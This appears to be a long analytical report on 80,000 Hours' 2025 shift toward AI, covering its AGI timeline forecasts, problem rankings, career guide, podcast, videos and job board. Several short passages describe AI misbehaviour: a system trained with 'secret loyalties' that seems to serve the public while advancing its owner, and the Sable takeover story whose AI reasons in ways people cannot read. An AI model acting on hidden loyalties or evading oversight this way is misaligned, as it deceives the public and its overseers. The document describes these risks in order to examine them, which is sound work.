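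Since March 2025, AI progress on the tasks that can be checked has supported Todd's argument. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, AI had saturated it by September 2026. However, the first version of Todd's article also cited as evidence a study reporting that an AI tool made leading materials scientists about 80% more productive. 80,000 Hours removed the study after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it had no confidence in the data.

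### How the date moved

Within months, 80,000 Hours was describing the forecast more cautiously. In June 2025 it told its newsletter subscribers that there was "a good chance" AGI would not arrive by 2030, and gave reasons to expect a longer wait (80,000 Hours, 2025). The announcement on its website used the phrase "AGI by 2030" through January 2026, after which 80,000 Hours changed it to "AGI within the next decade". In a note to the new version, 80,000 Hours says it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but now thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%.

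The note is compatible with a wider range of forecasts than it seems to be. It would fit probabilities of 30% for the years up to 2030 and 40% for the following five, which would make AGI by 2035 likely. It would also fit 10% and 15%, which would make AGI by then improbable. The May 2026 strategy page uses a deliberately conservative date of 2040, so it does not show which forecast is closer to the organisation's view.

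The note gives no reasons for the change, but Robert Wiblin's January 2026 podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, gives many reasons why people who follow AI moved their forecasts later during 2025. Wiblin (2026) first explains that many people had hoped models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also get better at messier tasks. The models got much better at mathematics and code, but they could not reliably book a flight or organise an event.

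The gains also looked hard to repeat. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from giving them more time to think, which costs money every time someone asks a question. A company could go from no thinking time to a minute fairly cheaply, but the world did not have enough chips for ten minutes or a hundred in ordinary use. Training models to reason also took a lot of compute. A model may write hundreds of pages on a problem and learn only whether its final answer was right, not which steps mattered. Toby Ord estimated that this training might use compute a millionth as efficiently as the older method of training models to predict the next word.

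Other reasons concerned the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress by letting AI systems design their successors. Companies need much more than software engineers to do that research, and improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The model behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, had left out the second effect, and including it moved the model's dates back by one to two years. According to Wiblin, the Metaculus forecast moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 in January 2026, so the site's central estimate was already later than 2030 before the announcement.

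Wiblin was not very confident in this explanation. AI companies had repeatedly exhausted one way of improving their models and found another, and he could not say whether that would happen again. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI research were fully automated in 2027, but he could imagine it happening in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030.

Six months later, Wiblin called the episode possibly the "worst-timed thing" he had ever published. In its successor, recorded on 3 July 2026, he said his timelines had shortened by about a year. Useful coding agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed. AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic had reported that its own models were speeding up its research. Anthropic's Mythos model had brought roughly six months of progress in three.

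One of Wiblin's January arguments had weakened too. Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks and found that using AI still cost around 3% as much as paying a person, even as the tasks became longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs. Wiblin therefore made each of his dates a year earlier, and fully automated AI research in 2028 now seemed plausible to him.

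The evidence on messy work still suggested a longer wait. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the loss is weak evidence of incompetence, but the agent's performance was far from AGI. Wiblin says no existing test can show whether AI is improving more slowly at messy tasks than at clean ones, which he considers one of the main open questions.

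### Todd's scenarios and the other forecasts of 2026

In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the podcast on 7 May 2026, Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He did not think everyone should plan for the shortest scenario, because a senior official may have the most influence now, while a new graduate may do better to spend some years building skills. Forecasters he respected had told him there was about a 10% chance that automated AI research would begin in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

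Todd attached numbers to three scenarios of this kind in the October 2026 version of his article. 80,000 Hours gives them roughly as follows, assuming no major pause in AI development:

- Fast, 40%: AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, perhaps as early as 2027.
- Medium, 30%: progress slows after 2029, but developers still reach such systems before 2036.
- Long and other outcomes, 30%: AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks and can't do the open-ended work that would transform the economy or science.

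In March 2025 Todd used only two scenarios, transformative AI by around 2030 or a slowdown, and treated them as equally likely. He now seems less confident about an early date, despite 18 months of faster progress than he expected, but part of the difference comes from adding a middle scenario. The new figures also seem to conflict with the note on the reworded announcement, since he gives the fast scenario more weight than the medium one. They may be compatible, because his fast scenario requires transformative effects within a few years, while AI that outperforms experts at almost everything might follow one to three years later, which could be after 2030. He says the probabilities can move by 25 percentage points from day to day, so a ten-point gap means little.

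Other forecasts are hard to compare with Todd's because they concern different events. Clark and Wiblin predicted the automation of AI research, which might come before AI can do most other work. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, expects an automated coder between 2027 and 2030 and broader abilities later.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, as reported by Wiblin in January 2026 | A system that passes set benchmarks, a robotics task and an imitation test | November 2033 |
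| AI Futures Project, as reported by 80,000 Hours in October 2026 | AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks | One to three years after an automated coder, so roughly 2028 to 2033 |
| Todd, October 2026 | AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people | Above 50% by 2035 |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | Plausible in 2028 |
| Clark, as reported by Qureshi in May 2026 | Automated AI research | 60% by the end of 2028 |

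The forecasts may conflict less than they seem to, because the earliest dates are for automated research and the later ones are for systems with much broader abilities. People disagree about how long those broader systems would take to follow automated research. Wiblin notes that if chips are the real constraint on research, a company that replaced all its staff with AI might only double its rate of progress, though progress might also become ten or twenty times as fast. He reports that some people in the industry expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2028, while others think it is still 15 to 25 years away.

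The Metaculus question, at least, stays the same over time. Its forecast date moved 28 months later between the start of 2025 and January 2026, so the expected wait grew from about six and a half years to nearly eight. The January 2026 forecast came before most of the evidence that shortened Wiblin's timelines that year.

### What a later date changes

The reason for ranking AI first still applies after the rewording, because 80,000 Hours ranked it first in 2016 without expecting AGI so soon. A chance of AGI by 2030 that is below half but substantial also fits the original word "plausible". As in the invented calculation above, a modest fall in the probability changes the decision only for people already close to their threshold.

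A later forecast weakens the argument from urgency. If AGI is more likely to come in 2033 than in 2029, a student has time to take a degree, and a reader who arrives through an article on global health has time to move to AI later. Advice that takes years to have an effect becomes more valuable, and so does the broad introduction to doing good that 80,000 Hours chose to stop expanding. But the delay also gives its advice on AI careers more time to take effect, so the dispute depends more on how many readers would come to AI through other causes.

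The shifting forecasts are another reason to favour a strategy that works across a range of dates. 80,000 Hours softened its wording early in 2026, and within months Wiblin's timelines had shortened again. An organisation that changed its programmes with each shift would be constantly reorganising. Changing the date and keeping the strategy made sense, provided that the strategy does not depend on AGI arriving by 2030 and that the organisation can say what evidence would change its mind.

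### Conditions for reversing the decision

untanglerfish had that last requirement in mind when asking 80,000 Hours to tie a return to its broader work to AI investment or benchmarks. The commenter wanted to reassure people working on other causes that AI would not irreversibly take over effective altruism. The request assumed that 80,000 Hours changed its focus because it expected AGI soon. To the extent that 80,000 Hours would prioritize AI even if AGI were far away, it has less reason to return to its broader work if the forecast date passes without AGI.

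The organisation's own promise to look for warning signs was vaguer. Bowerman gave two examples of news that might prompt a rethink, one about the likely path of AI and the other about whether the organisation was having an effect. The reworded announcement repeats the promise without listing any signs. The update for the second half of 2025, which points readers to Wiblin's episode on timelines, lists none either. Staff have discussed the evidence on timelines openly and at length, but they don't say in any of these documents what result would lead them to change course.

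Good conditions are harder to write than they seem. In August 2025, a promise tied to FrontierMath would have looked demanding, because Todd did not expect a score of 97% until 2030. Models passed the test four years earlier than he expected, but they still could not run a café. A condition based on a minimum level of investment has a different weakness, because spending could fall in a recession and recover soon afterwards.

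Todd's own argument suggests better conditions. By his account, the most likely period for AGI will have passed if, by 2032, compute growth has slowed, AI still does little of the research and its revenue has levelled off. Wiblin has said that AI-run shops turning a profit in competition with human managers would move him the other way. 80,000 Hours could publish conditions like these without making the return automatic. For example, it could promise to review its strategy publicly if they were met.

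## The website and the career guide

Written articles changed more than most of what 80,000 Hours produces, because each new article on another cause takes the place of one on AI. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) lists the new articles the organisation was writing or considering in October 2024, five months before the refocus. Their topics were global health, wild animal suffering, invertebrate welfare, global priorities research, building capacity to solve the top problems, and further problems connected with transformative AI. Only the last of these clearly fitted the new approach.

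### The rule for new articles

Under its March 2025 rule, 80,000 Hours would generally publish no new articles unrelated to AGI and might make old ones less prominent. It left cases such as further updates on mirror bacteria to judgement. These bacteria would be dangerous whether or not AI advances, so it is hard to justify writing about them on the grounds that it helps AI go better. Cody Fenwick, who defended the refocus in the forum thread, said staff had written the earlier update because the risk seemed especially pressing.

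Pandemics in general qualify more easily, and 80,000 Hours updated its main profile on them in May 2026. Global health and climate change are less closely linked to the risks from AI, so articles about them are more likely to go out of date.

Fenwick argued that the older material would still help readers who doubt that AI will have a big impact in the next few decades, but it will help them less each year. 80,000 Hours warns on its list of problems that its views on subjects unrelated to AI are unlikely to stay current because it no longer actively investigates them.

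Climate change shows how quickly such views can become outdated. In a 2022 article, 80,000 Hours cited an estimate of $640 billion a year in global climate finance. By October 2024 the latest estimate was $1.265 trillion, more than 3,000 times the funding for work against factory farming. 80,000 Hours moved climate change down its ranking partly for that reason. If it had already stopped following the subject, it would probably have kept the old figure and rank.

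### New material on AI

The web team used the time it saved to build a section of the site devoted to AI, which includes Todd's article on AGI by 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, the team also rewrote much of its article on AI systems that seek power and published three problem profiles:

- AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses advanced AI to take control of a country or more.
- Catastrophic AI misuse, in which malicious people use AI to create new and extremely dangerous weapons.
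- Gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to hand over control to AI systems bit by bit.

All three could happen even if developers learned to make AI systems do what they are told, so the new profiles went well beyond the older one on misaligned AI.

The profile on power grabs replaced an earlier one on stable totalitarianism, because 80,000 Hours thought a small group could gain dangerous control without creating a totalitarian state. For example, a developer could train a system with "secret loyalties", so that it appears to serve the public but advances its owner's interests, and a government or army might adopt it without knowing. So few people work on power grabs that 80,000 Hours thought an extra person might do more good there than on the risk of an AI takeover. It also accepted that the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it.

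80,000 Hours later gave the subject the broader name "extreme power concentration". *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the later version, discusses an argument that power grabs are the most important route to such concentration. The post leaves open whether, even if this argument is right, people should try to stop a power grab at a late stage or prevent the slow erosion of checks and balances that might precede it.

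The site also gained more practical articles. *EA organization updates July 2025* (2025) mentions one on how to avoid losing a job to AI and a list of resources for learning technical AI safety. But 80,000 Hours admitted in June 2025 that it did not yet have well-developed career advice for all the problems in its new profiles, so a reader who thought power grabs were the most urgent problem might have struggled to find out which job to apply for. It suggested that interested readers begin by learning what researchers knew about the problems.

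### The ranked list before and after

80,000 Hours revised its list of the world's most pressing problems in October 2024, before the refocus, and again in June 2025, after it.

| Problem | October 2024 | After the June 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | Top, with one profile mainly about misaligned systems | Power-seeking AI first and power concentration second, with several more AI problems listed as emerging |
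| Engineered pandemics | Among the top problems | Third |
| Nuclear weapons | A separate problem, roughly level with factory farming | Part of great power conflict, which comes fourth among the core problems |
| Factory farming | Newly among the top problems | Below great power conflict |
| Global health | Among "other pressing problems" | Below factory farming |
| Climate change | Moved down beside global health | Below global health |
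| Building effective altruism, improving institutions, global priorities research | On the list | Off the list, with the articles still online |

80,000 Hours stopped ranking climate change among the top problems before the refocus. It cited the growth in funding and lower projections of warming. The warming expected by 2100 under current policies fell from about 3.9°C in 2014 to about 2.7°C ten years later. 80,000 Hours judged that warming on this scale would cause immense harm but was much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause human extinction.

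Factory farming moved up in the same revision, after a new profile estimated that people kill between 1.6 and 4.5 trillion farmed animals a year. 80,000 Hours placed it roughly level with the smaller existential risks and below AI. The June 2025 revision mostly added detail about AI and merged separate categories into one ranking, so global health and climate change are no longer listed under "other pressing problems". It hardly changed the order of the problems unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours says that even the problems near the bottom of the ranking are hugely more pressing than most problems people work on in their careers.

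Visitors can still easily find profiles of problems other than AI. In autumn 2026, the problem profiles in the site's Resources menu included factory farming, global health and climate change under "Core problems". Nuclear weapons no longer had an entry there, but the site covered them in a profile on great power conflict and a career path called "Nuclear weapons safety and security". Careers in the other areas were harder to find. The menu listed nine career paths focused on AI and eight others, none of them specifically about global health, farmed animals or the climate. AI careers also had a link in the main bar at the top of every page. 80,000 Hours directs readers interested in a wider range of issues to Probably Good.

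80,000 Hours says its ranking depends on its values and its forecast. It says AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rank higher, for a reader who rejected its views on AGI, existential risk, future generations and speculative work. If that reader also rejected moral concern for animals, global health might come first. But a short forecast can support the ranking without longtermism. A reader who cares only about people alive today and expects transformative AGI as soon as 2030 might still put AI and pandemics at the top because both threaten those people.

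The list also reaches people who may know nothing about this background. Small Wars Journal (2026), an online magazine about conflict, reproduced it in January 2026 as a list of emerging world crises. In that copy, AGI is "possibly arriving as soon as 2030", but by March 80,000 Hours had changed the phrase to "within the next decade".

### Why the career guide went ahead

80,000 Hours made its largest exception for the career guide, which is meant to help readers whichever cause they prefer. In 2024, it had decided to publish a new edition with Penguin Random House. When it announced the refocus, it said that the text was nearly ready and that the book would reach more people and teach them to think about the impact of their careers. That habit would be useful to people who went on to work on AI.

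The results of the previous edition gave some support to the hope of reaching more people. In the month after its release in 2023, newsletter sign-ups were 212% higher than in the month before, and over six months weekly engagement time on the site rose by about 30%. 80,000 Hours was also spending heavily on advertising in those years, so the guide may not have caused all of this growth.

The career guide took more writing time than the announcement had suggested, although some of that time went into new material on AI. Todd spent most of the following year revising the text with the web team's help. According to 80,000 Hours, a new book about careers in the age of AI might well have been more popular but would have taken about four times as long. The guide came out in the United States on 26 May 2026 and in Britain two days later.

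### What the new edition says about AI

In its update for the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours reported two new chapters on AI, one about the job market and one about why AI is the most pressing issue. Todd's *I'm publishing a book* also mentions a third new chapter, on how to make career decisions, which is not mainly about AI.

The contents page lists 15 chapters, none with AI in its title. "How to Make Career Decisions" is easy to identify, and "Which Skills Will Be Most Useful in the Future?" must be the chapter on AI and jobs. The material on AI risks is probably in chapter 5, "What's the World's Most Pressing Problem?" The previous edition had a chapter on the same question, so "new" may mean heavily rewritten.

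The online text of chapter 5, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, discusses several other causes before it recommends AI. It begins with global health, where some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000, while health agencies in Britain and the United States will spend over $1 million to save one. It then discusses factory farming, including a campaign that cost about $85 million, persuaded hundreds of companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and spared around a billion birds from cages.

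On climate change, the chapter discusses a pessimistic estimate that warming could cut world output by 30%. If the economy grows by 2.5% a year for 75 years, people will be about six times richer, or 4.2 times richer after the cut (6 × 0.7). This supports the claim that civilisation would survive, but an average can hide great harm to the poorest people, who the chapter says will suffer most.

The chapter then ranks the risks from advanced AI highest, naming loss of control over autonomous systems and dictators using AI to concentrate power. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals and keep them in check. The guide's method can fairly be said to work for any cause, but the guide is also clear about which cause comes first. In the previous guide, 80,000 Hours' *The world’s biggest problems* similarly told readers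 early on that the organisation considered catastrophic risks more pressing than global poverty.

The chapter ranks AI well above climate change, but the publisher, Penguin Random House, softened this for buyers, telling them that having a positive impact "might involve focusing on AI as much as on climate change".

### How reviewers and readers received it

The trade magazine Publishers Weekly called the book "deeply researched" and said Todd used data convincingly to challenge conventional wisdom. Its review mentions pandemics and the risks of advanced AI among the problems he suggests working on, but is mostly about careers in general. Vox's *How to make the most important choice of your life* introduced Todd's advice by describing a fragile job market that AI was making worse.

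Russ Roberts, who hosts the economics podcast EconTalk, interviewed Todd on 6 May. The summary in the Hoover Institution's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026) describes a debate about whether Jeff Bezos has lived a worthy life and why most people won't give away 10% of their income. On the EA Forum, a commenter under 80,000 Hours' announcement welcomed the book and was delighted to see new cartoons. These responses suggest that the guide still works as a general introduction and can interest people who don't already accept the argument about AI.

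Penguin describes the book on its British website as an instant Sunday Times bestseller. 80,000 Hours had asked supporters to order early because most bestseller lists count advance orders as first-week sales, so the ranking partly reflects how many existing followers it could persuade to order. According to 80,000 Hours, its self-published 2017 edition found about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped the new one would reach about 200,000 within two years, but an early bestseller ranking does not show whether it will.

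### Web traffic and the marketing cut

Traffic to the site was still growing in the year before the refocus, according to figures from 80,000 Hours:

| Year | Visits | Engagement hours | Minutes per visit (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.45 million | 108,737 | 1.9 |
| 2021 | 2.84 million | 86,822 | 1.8 |
| 2022 | 4.59 million | 119,649 | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 6.00 million | 153,164 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 6.61 million | 157,239 | 1.4 |

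Visits rose by 10% in 2024, and engagement hours rose by less than 3%. Over the four years, the average time per visit fell from about 1.9 minutes to 1.4. A growing share of casual visitors from advertisements could explain the drop, although the way 80,000 Hours counts time from paid marketing may also have affected the average.

Website visits fell in 2025, which 80,000 Hours attributes mainly to a reduction in marketing aimed at gaining newsletter subscribers during the second half of the year. The newsletter's growth also slowed in 2025, after its list had doubled from 279,037 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 562,535 at the end of 2024.

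The cut, from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, followed the internal analysis, which found that advertisements were poor value. The organisation could have reached that conclusion while still covering every cause, though the refocus may have influenced which users it considered promising. The cut and the refocus came in the same year, so a fall in total visits can't show how many readers the site lost by concentrating on AI.

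The one change the marketing team made because of the refocus was to start trying to reach "AI-first" audiences, people who come to 80,000 Hours through an interest in AI rather than in doing good generally. These trials could help show whether new readers can replace those who would once have arrived through global health or animal welfare. 80,000 Hours' review mentions the trials but gives no results.

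Website visits are also becoming a poorer measure of how many people the advice reaches. 80,000 Hours hoped that updating the online guide would make it more prominent in AI summaries, and people who read its advice there may never visit the site. Separate figures for AI articles and other articles, from before and after March 2025, would be more informative about the refocus than the total.

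## The podcast and the video programme

The podcast had more to change than most other programmes because its hosts had always covered a wide range of subjects. In the thread under Bowerman's announcement, Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, wrote that only about 12 of the 38 episodes (32%) on the main feed in 2024 had focused on AI. She thought this did not match how urgent the team considered the issue. The team tentatively expected about 80% of its releases over the next two years to be about AI.

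The later review by 80,000 Hours counts 45 interviews on the main feed in 2024, seven more than the other source, and neither explains the difference. AI's share for 2024 could therefore be anywhere from 27%, if none of those seven interviews was about AI, to 42%, if all of them were. On any of these figures, the plan meant roughly doubling or tripling AI's share.

The target would leave one-fifth of episodes for other subjects, so the number of those episodes depends on total output. By Rodriguez's figures, 26 episodes in 2024 were on other subjects, and at the same output the plan would allow about eight a year. In mid-2025 the team was considering as many as three episodes a week, or about 156 a year, which would allow 31 on other subjects, more than in 2024. Output has not grown nearly that much. From 31 March to 6 August 2026 the feed carried 20 releases, just over one a week, which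 would allow about 11 a year on other subjects.

### Counting the episodes

Episode titles and descriptions give a rough check on the 80% figure. The count below covers releases from episode 236, in early 2026, to 6 August 2026, including essays, article readings and compilations. A release counts as being about AI if AI is the main subject of its title or description, even if it discusses AI's implications for nuclear weapons or pandemics.

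| Main subject | Releases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 19 | Yoshua Bengio on safe superintelligence, Rose Hadshar on AI and political power |
| Something else | 3 | A ceasefire in Ukraine, global health, what makes a dream job |
| Unclear from the title | 3 | Todd on updating career advice, war between galaxies, Spencer Greenberg on staying sane |

AI's share is 76%, or 88% if all three unclear releases count, so the team was close to its target in this period.

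One host's record is the best guide to the first year after the refocus. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* for Rodriguez lists 15 podcast releases between the announcement and November 2026, and by the same rule 12 of them (80%) are about AI. In 2024, 3 of her 24 releases on the main podcast were about AI, or 4 if an interview about robots is counted. She had covered AI less often than the show as a whole, so her change was larger than the show's.

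Counting releases equally gives a 21-minute essay as much weight as a four-hour compilation. Between 17 March and 22 April 2026, two of the eight releases were about other subjects, but they made up about a third of the running time. Most of that third came from the global health compilation, in which 17 past guests discuss topics such as lead poisoning and pesticide bans. The compilation contains little new work on global health, and none of the 25 releases in the count was a new interview about global health or animal welfare.

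Other subjects now tend to come up because of their connection with AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* (2026), Richard Moulange discusses how AI could help people make biological weapons, and which defences might work. Another episode is about whether AI could find nuclear submarines hidden in the ocean, which would weaken a country's ability to respond to a nuclear attack. Both episodes fit the March 2025 test of whether work helps AI go better.

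The podcast's description changed too. In November 2025, its Apple Podcasts entry still described conversations about "the world's most pressing problems", 80,000 Hours' usual subject. By April 2026, the organisation was promising "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence".

### The case for covering other causes

A listener objected in the March 2025 thread that a single podcast episode could do a great deal for a neglected problem by bringing it new interest, workers and donations. The listener's example was Meghan Barrett's interview about insects, which they thought had been very influential. They guessed that few of the people drawn in by such an episode would otherwise have given similar time or money to AI safety, so the work on insects would mostly add to the world's total effort. The listener thought losing such episodes could be "close to disastrous" for the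 other causes.

The listener accepted that the episodes still took staff time, and proposed reducing it by having other groups record interviews for the podcast's feed, or for a separate series under its name. 80,000 Hours could reject any that were not good enough.

Rodriguez, who had herself interviewed Barrett, agreed that the change would limit the podcast's ability to encourage work on other problems and that some people would be less keen to listen. She had loved covering invertebrate welfare, global health and wild animal suffering, and was very sad that the team would do less of it. She still endorsed the decision because she thought the podcast could contribute more to discussion of what the team believed was the most important issue of the decade.

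Her reply did not address the proposal about outside groups, which deserved an answer because it dealt directly with the staff shortage. At the time, hosts did most of the research and publicity for their own episodes, so an outside group that took over these tasks would have saved them a lot of work. 80,000 Hours would still have had to check the episodes, and subscribers who came for AI might have lost interest in a mixed feed, though the listener thought variety might help keep a broad audience. Neither of them had figures on which effect would be larger, but a trial of a few episodes could have supplied some.

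### Complaints of repetition

In late 2025, the person who had taken over strategy for 80,000 Hours' podcast wrote in a forum post, *changes to the 80k podcast*, that about 80% of episodes would be on AI "for the foreseeable future". One of the post's arguments for a bigger podcast team was that many people in positions of power now have to make decisions about AI without any background in it. The team wanted to help them in their current jobs, as well as help people choose new ones. It planned more episodes, more hosts and new formats, including essays spoken to the camera, such as Wiblin's on AI timelines. By August 2026 the show had its two established hosts, Wiblin and Rodriguez, and two newer ones, Zershaaneh Qureshi and Tom Reed.

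Several listeners replied that the show had become less interesting. One had recommended it to dozens of people over the years but to nobody since it switched to AI. Another found much non-technical discussion of AI repetitive. This listener also argued that the change worked against the team's own aim, because the people it could influence most have power but no settled views on AI, and they are unlikely to listen to a show made for people who already think AI is very important.

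Another commenter suggested inviting François Chollet, Richard Sutton or Yann LeCun, researchers who doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI. Even if the hosts were 95% sure these guests were wrong, they would have to work out why, and would learn to persuade people with different assumptions.

A member of the podcast team wrote that they had independently begun to worry about the show being "too narrow and repetitive" and would take the comments into account when planning the next year. But they did not expect the show to interest EA Forum users as much as it once had, because the team now had a different idea of how the podcast would do good.

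The complaints came from a handful of people on a forum full of the show's traditional audience, so they are poor evidence of what new listeners think, but they do suggest that the show lost some of the people who used to recommend it. The 2026 episodes include some disagreement. Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, discusses where he disagrees with "doomers", and Toby Ord discusses mistakes in AGI timelines. None of the three sceptics the commenter named appears in the 25 releases counted above.

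### AI in Context

80,000 Hours decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, well before it announced the refocus. Its marketing team had made successful videos about pressing problems, and audiences were moving from text to video. Chana Messinger, who took charge of the programme in February 2025, recruited Aric Floyd to present its YouTube channel, AI in Context. The channel launched on 9 July 2025 with a 34-minute film about the AI 2027 scenario.

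According to 80,000 Hours, the film had nearly two million views in its first week, over three million in its first month and 5.1 million by the September 2025 review. By then the channel had more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the organisation's much older main YouTube channel.

The second film, released on 2 October 2025, is about an incident in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". By early 2026 it had passed three million views, according to 80,000 Hours, and Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube, had recommended it. This second success, on a different subject, suggests that the fame of AI 2027 was not the only reason the first film did well.

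The third film, released in early 2026, covers a more extreme claim. It is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI will kill everyone if companies build it in anything like the current way. 80,000 Hours considers the risk of human extinction worth taking very seriously, but says it is not certain that AI could cause it.

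The book includes a story about an AI system called Sable. To fit the story and the main arguments into 40 minutes, the filmmakers cut parts of the plot. They also changed how Sable works. In the book, it can reason in raw numbers that people cannot read, and can think as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips. In the film, it reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, like a more capable version of current language models. 80,000 Hours published a list of these changes and said it wanted to show that a dangerous situation might not require a major technical breakthrough. The change makes the story easier to connect with today's AI, but the story's plausibility is still only weak evidence that its events are likely.

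### Listening and watching time

The podcast's audience was growing for years before the refocus, as figures from 80,000 Hours show:

| Year | Interviews on the main feed | Hours of listening and watching | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 |
| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 |
| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 |
| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 |

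Total listening time in 2024 was equivalent to 43 people listening at every moment of the year. By June 2025 the annual rate had risen 49% to 560,000 hours, or about 64 people. Subscribers on Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts totalled about 127,000 by late 2025.

YouTube accounts for most of the recent growth. Its share of listening and watching time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. The team had begun to put video first in late 2024, and between 2023 and 2024 total time rose by 22% while time on the audio platforms stayed mostly flat. In March 2025 the podcast beat its previous monthly record by 43%, and in June it beat the March record by 59%. June's total was therefore about 2.3 times the record before March. Platforms other than YouTube supplied 36% of June's total, or about 0.8 times that earlier record, so they can't have contributed much to the rise.

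The refocus cannot explain the March record, because 80,000 Hours announced the change on 20 March and new episodes take time to make. It may have helped in June, when public interest in AI was also growing. The moves to video and to AI came so close together that the totals cannot show how much each contributed. Comparing AI episodes with other episodes on the same platform would be more useful, especially among people who subscribed before 2025.

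These podcast figures leave out the video programme, AI in Context. By the time of the review, the organisation's engagement hours for 2025 were already more than double the total for all of 2024, mainly because of video. A single film could have this effect. If viewers watched for an average of ten minutes, a figure invented for illustration, 5.1 million views would come to 850,000 hours, well above the organisation's total for 2024.

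### From views to careers

The video programme aims to cause career changes, increase respect for ideas about AI risk and motivate people to act. View counts don't directly measure any of these. The AI 2027 film would have produced 51 career changes by September 2025 if one view in 100,000 led to one, but only five if the rate was one in a million. Some people may also have watched more than once. At the time of the review, 80,000 Hours had not decided which measures to use for the programme.

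Watching time is a somewhat better measure, since someone who spends two hours on an interview is at least interested in it. But 80,000 Hours cautioned that its YouTube audience might be less engaged than its audience elsewhere, which could make the growth there less exciting than it looks. An hour on YouTube may therefore be worth less to the organisation than an hour on an audio platform.

Better evidence that the podcast has influenced careers comes from before the refocus. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed people about what had interested them in work on global catastrophic risks. Of those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% said the podcast was an important part of that influence. In a 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, the podcast did about as well as the movement's conferences when respondents named what had helped them have an impact.

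80,000 Hours used both surveys to argue for spending more on the podcast. The surveys support the view that long interviews can change what people do with their careers. But the respondents had heard a show that covered many causes, and they may have come to AI through an episode about something else. Asking the same questions of people who first found the show after March 2025 would help show whether the narrower podcast has a similar effect.

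## The job board

At first, the job board changed less than the articles or the podcast because listing jobs outside AI took staff so little time. 80,000 Hours says its staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, and normally spend less than a minute on each vacancy when they already know the employer and the type of role. Unfamiliar employers take longer, and staff sometimes consult outside experts about them.

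The board had grown quickly before the refocus, according to the review by 80,000 Hours:

| Year | Vacancies published | Clicks on vacancies | Clicks per vacancy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

Over about two years, the team more than halved the staff time needed to run the board while clicks doubled. The team credits automation and a better design. Each hour of staff work therefore led to more than four times as many clicks as before, and keeping other causes on the board took even less staff time.

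### The rules of March 2025

Conor Barnes, who manages the board, explained the new rules in two comments under Bowerman's announcement (collected on the EA Forum in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*). Barnes took a broad view of what was relevant to AGI and still included biosecurity, nuclear security and even some work on building effective altruism. Barnes thought all of these were important if AGI might come soon.

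Roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change faced a higher bar, mainly because staff would put less effort into finding them. For global health and animal welfare, Barnes could rely on GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start them. Barnes named no equivalent for climate change. Much of the time staff had spent looking for further roles and judging borderline ones would move to AI safety.

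The rule thus kept the listings that were quick to process and cut back on those that took longer. It would barely affect a charity that GiveWell recommends, but a new charity that no evaluator had assessed might never appear on the board. 80,000 Hours accepted that it might miss less established organisations and roles.

### Highlighted roles and employers

Barnes also wanted to draw more attention to the best roles, since some roles that qualify for the board may do far more good than others. Staff chose these partly based on conversations with experts and tagged them "highlighted". By August 2026, visitors could set the board to show only the highlighted roles.

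The list of organisations changed more. It used to feature the top employers in each problem area, but after the refocus it concentrated on those with promising jobs for making AGI go well. In autumn 2026 the list had 54 entries, including a few collections such as US policy fellowships. Forty-seven had the tag for AI safety and policy, and the other seven worked on biosecurity, nuclear security, relations with China or effective altruism. No entry had a tag for global health, animal welfare or climate change, so a person browsing by employer would not learn that the board covered those areas.

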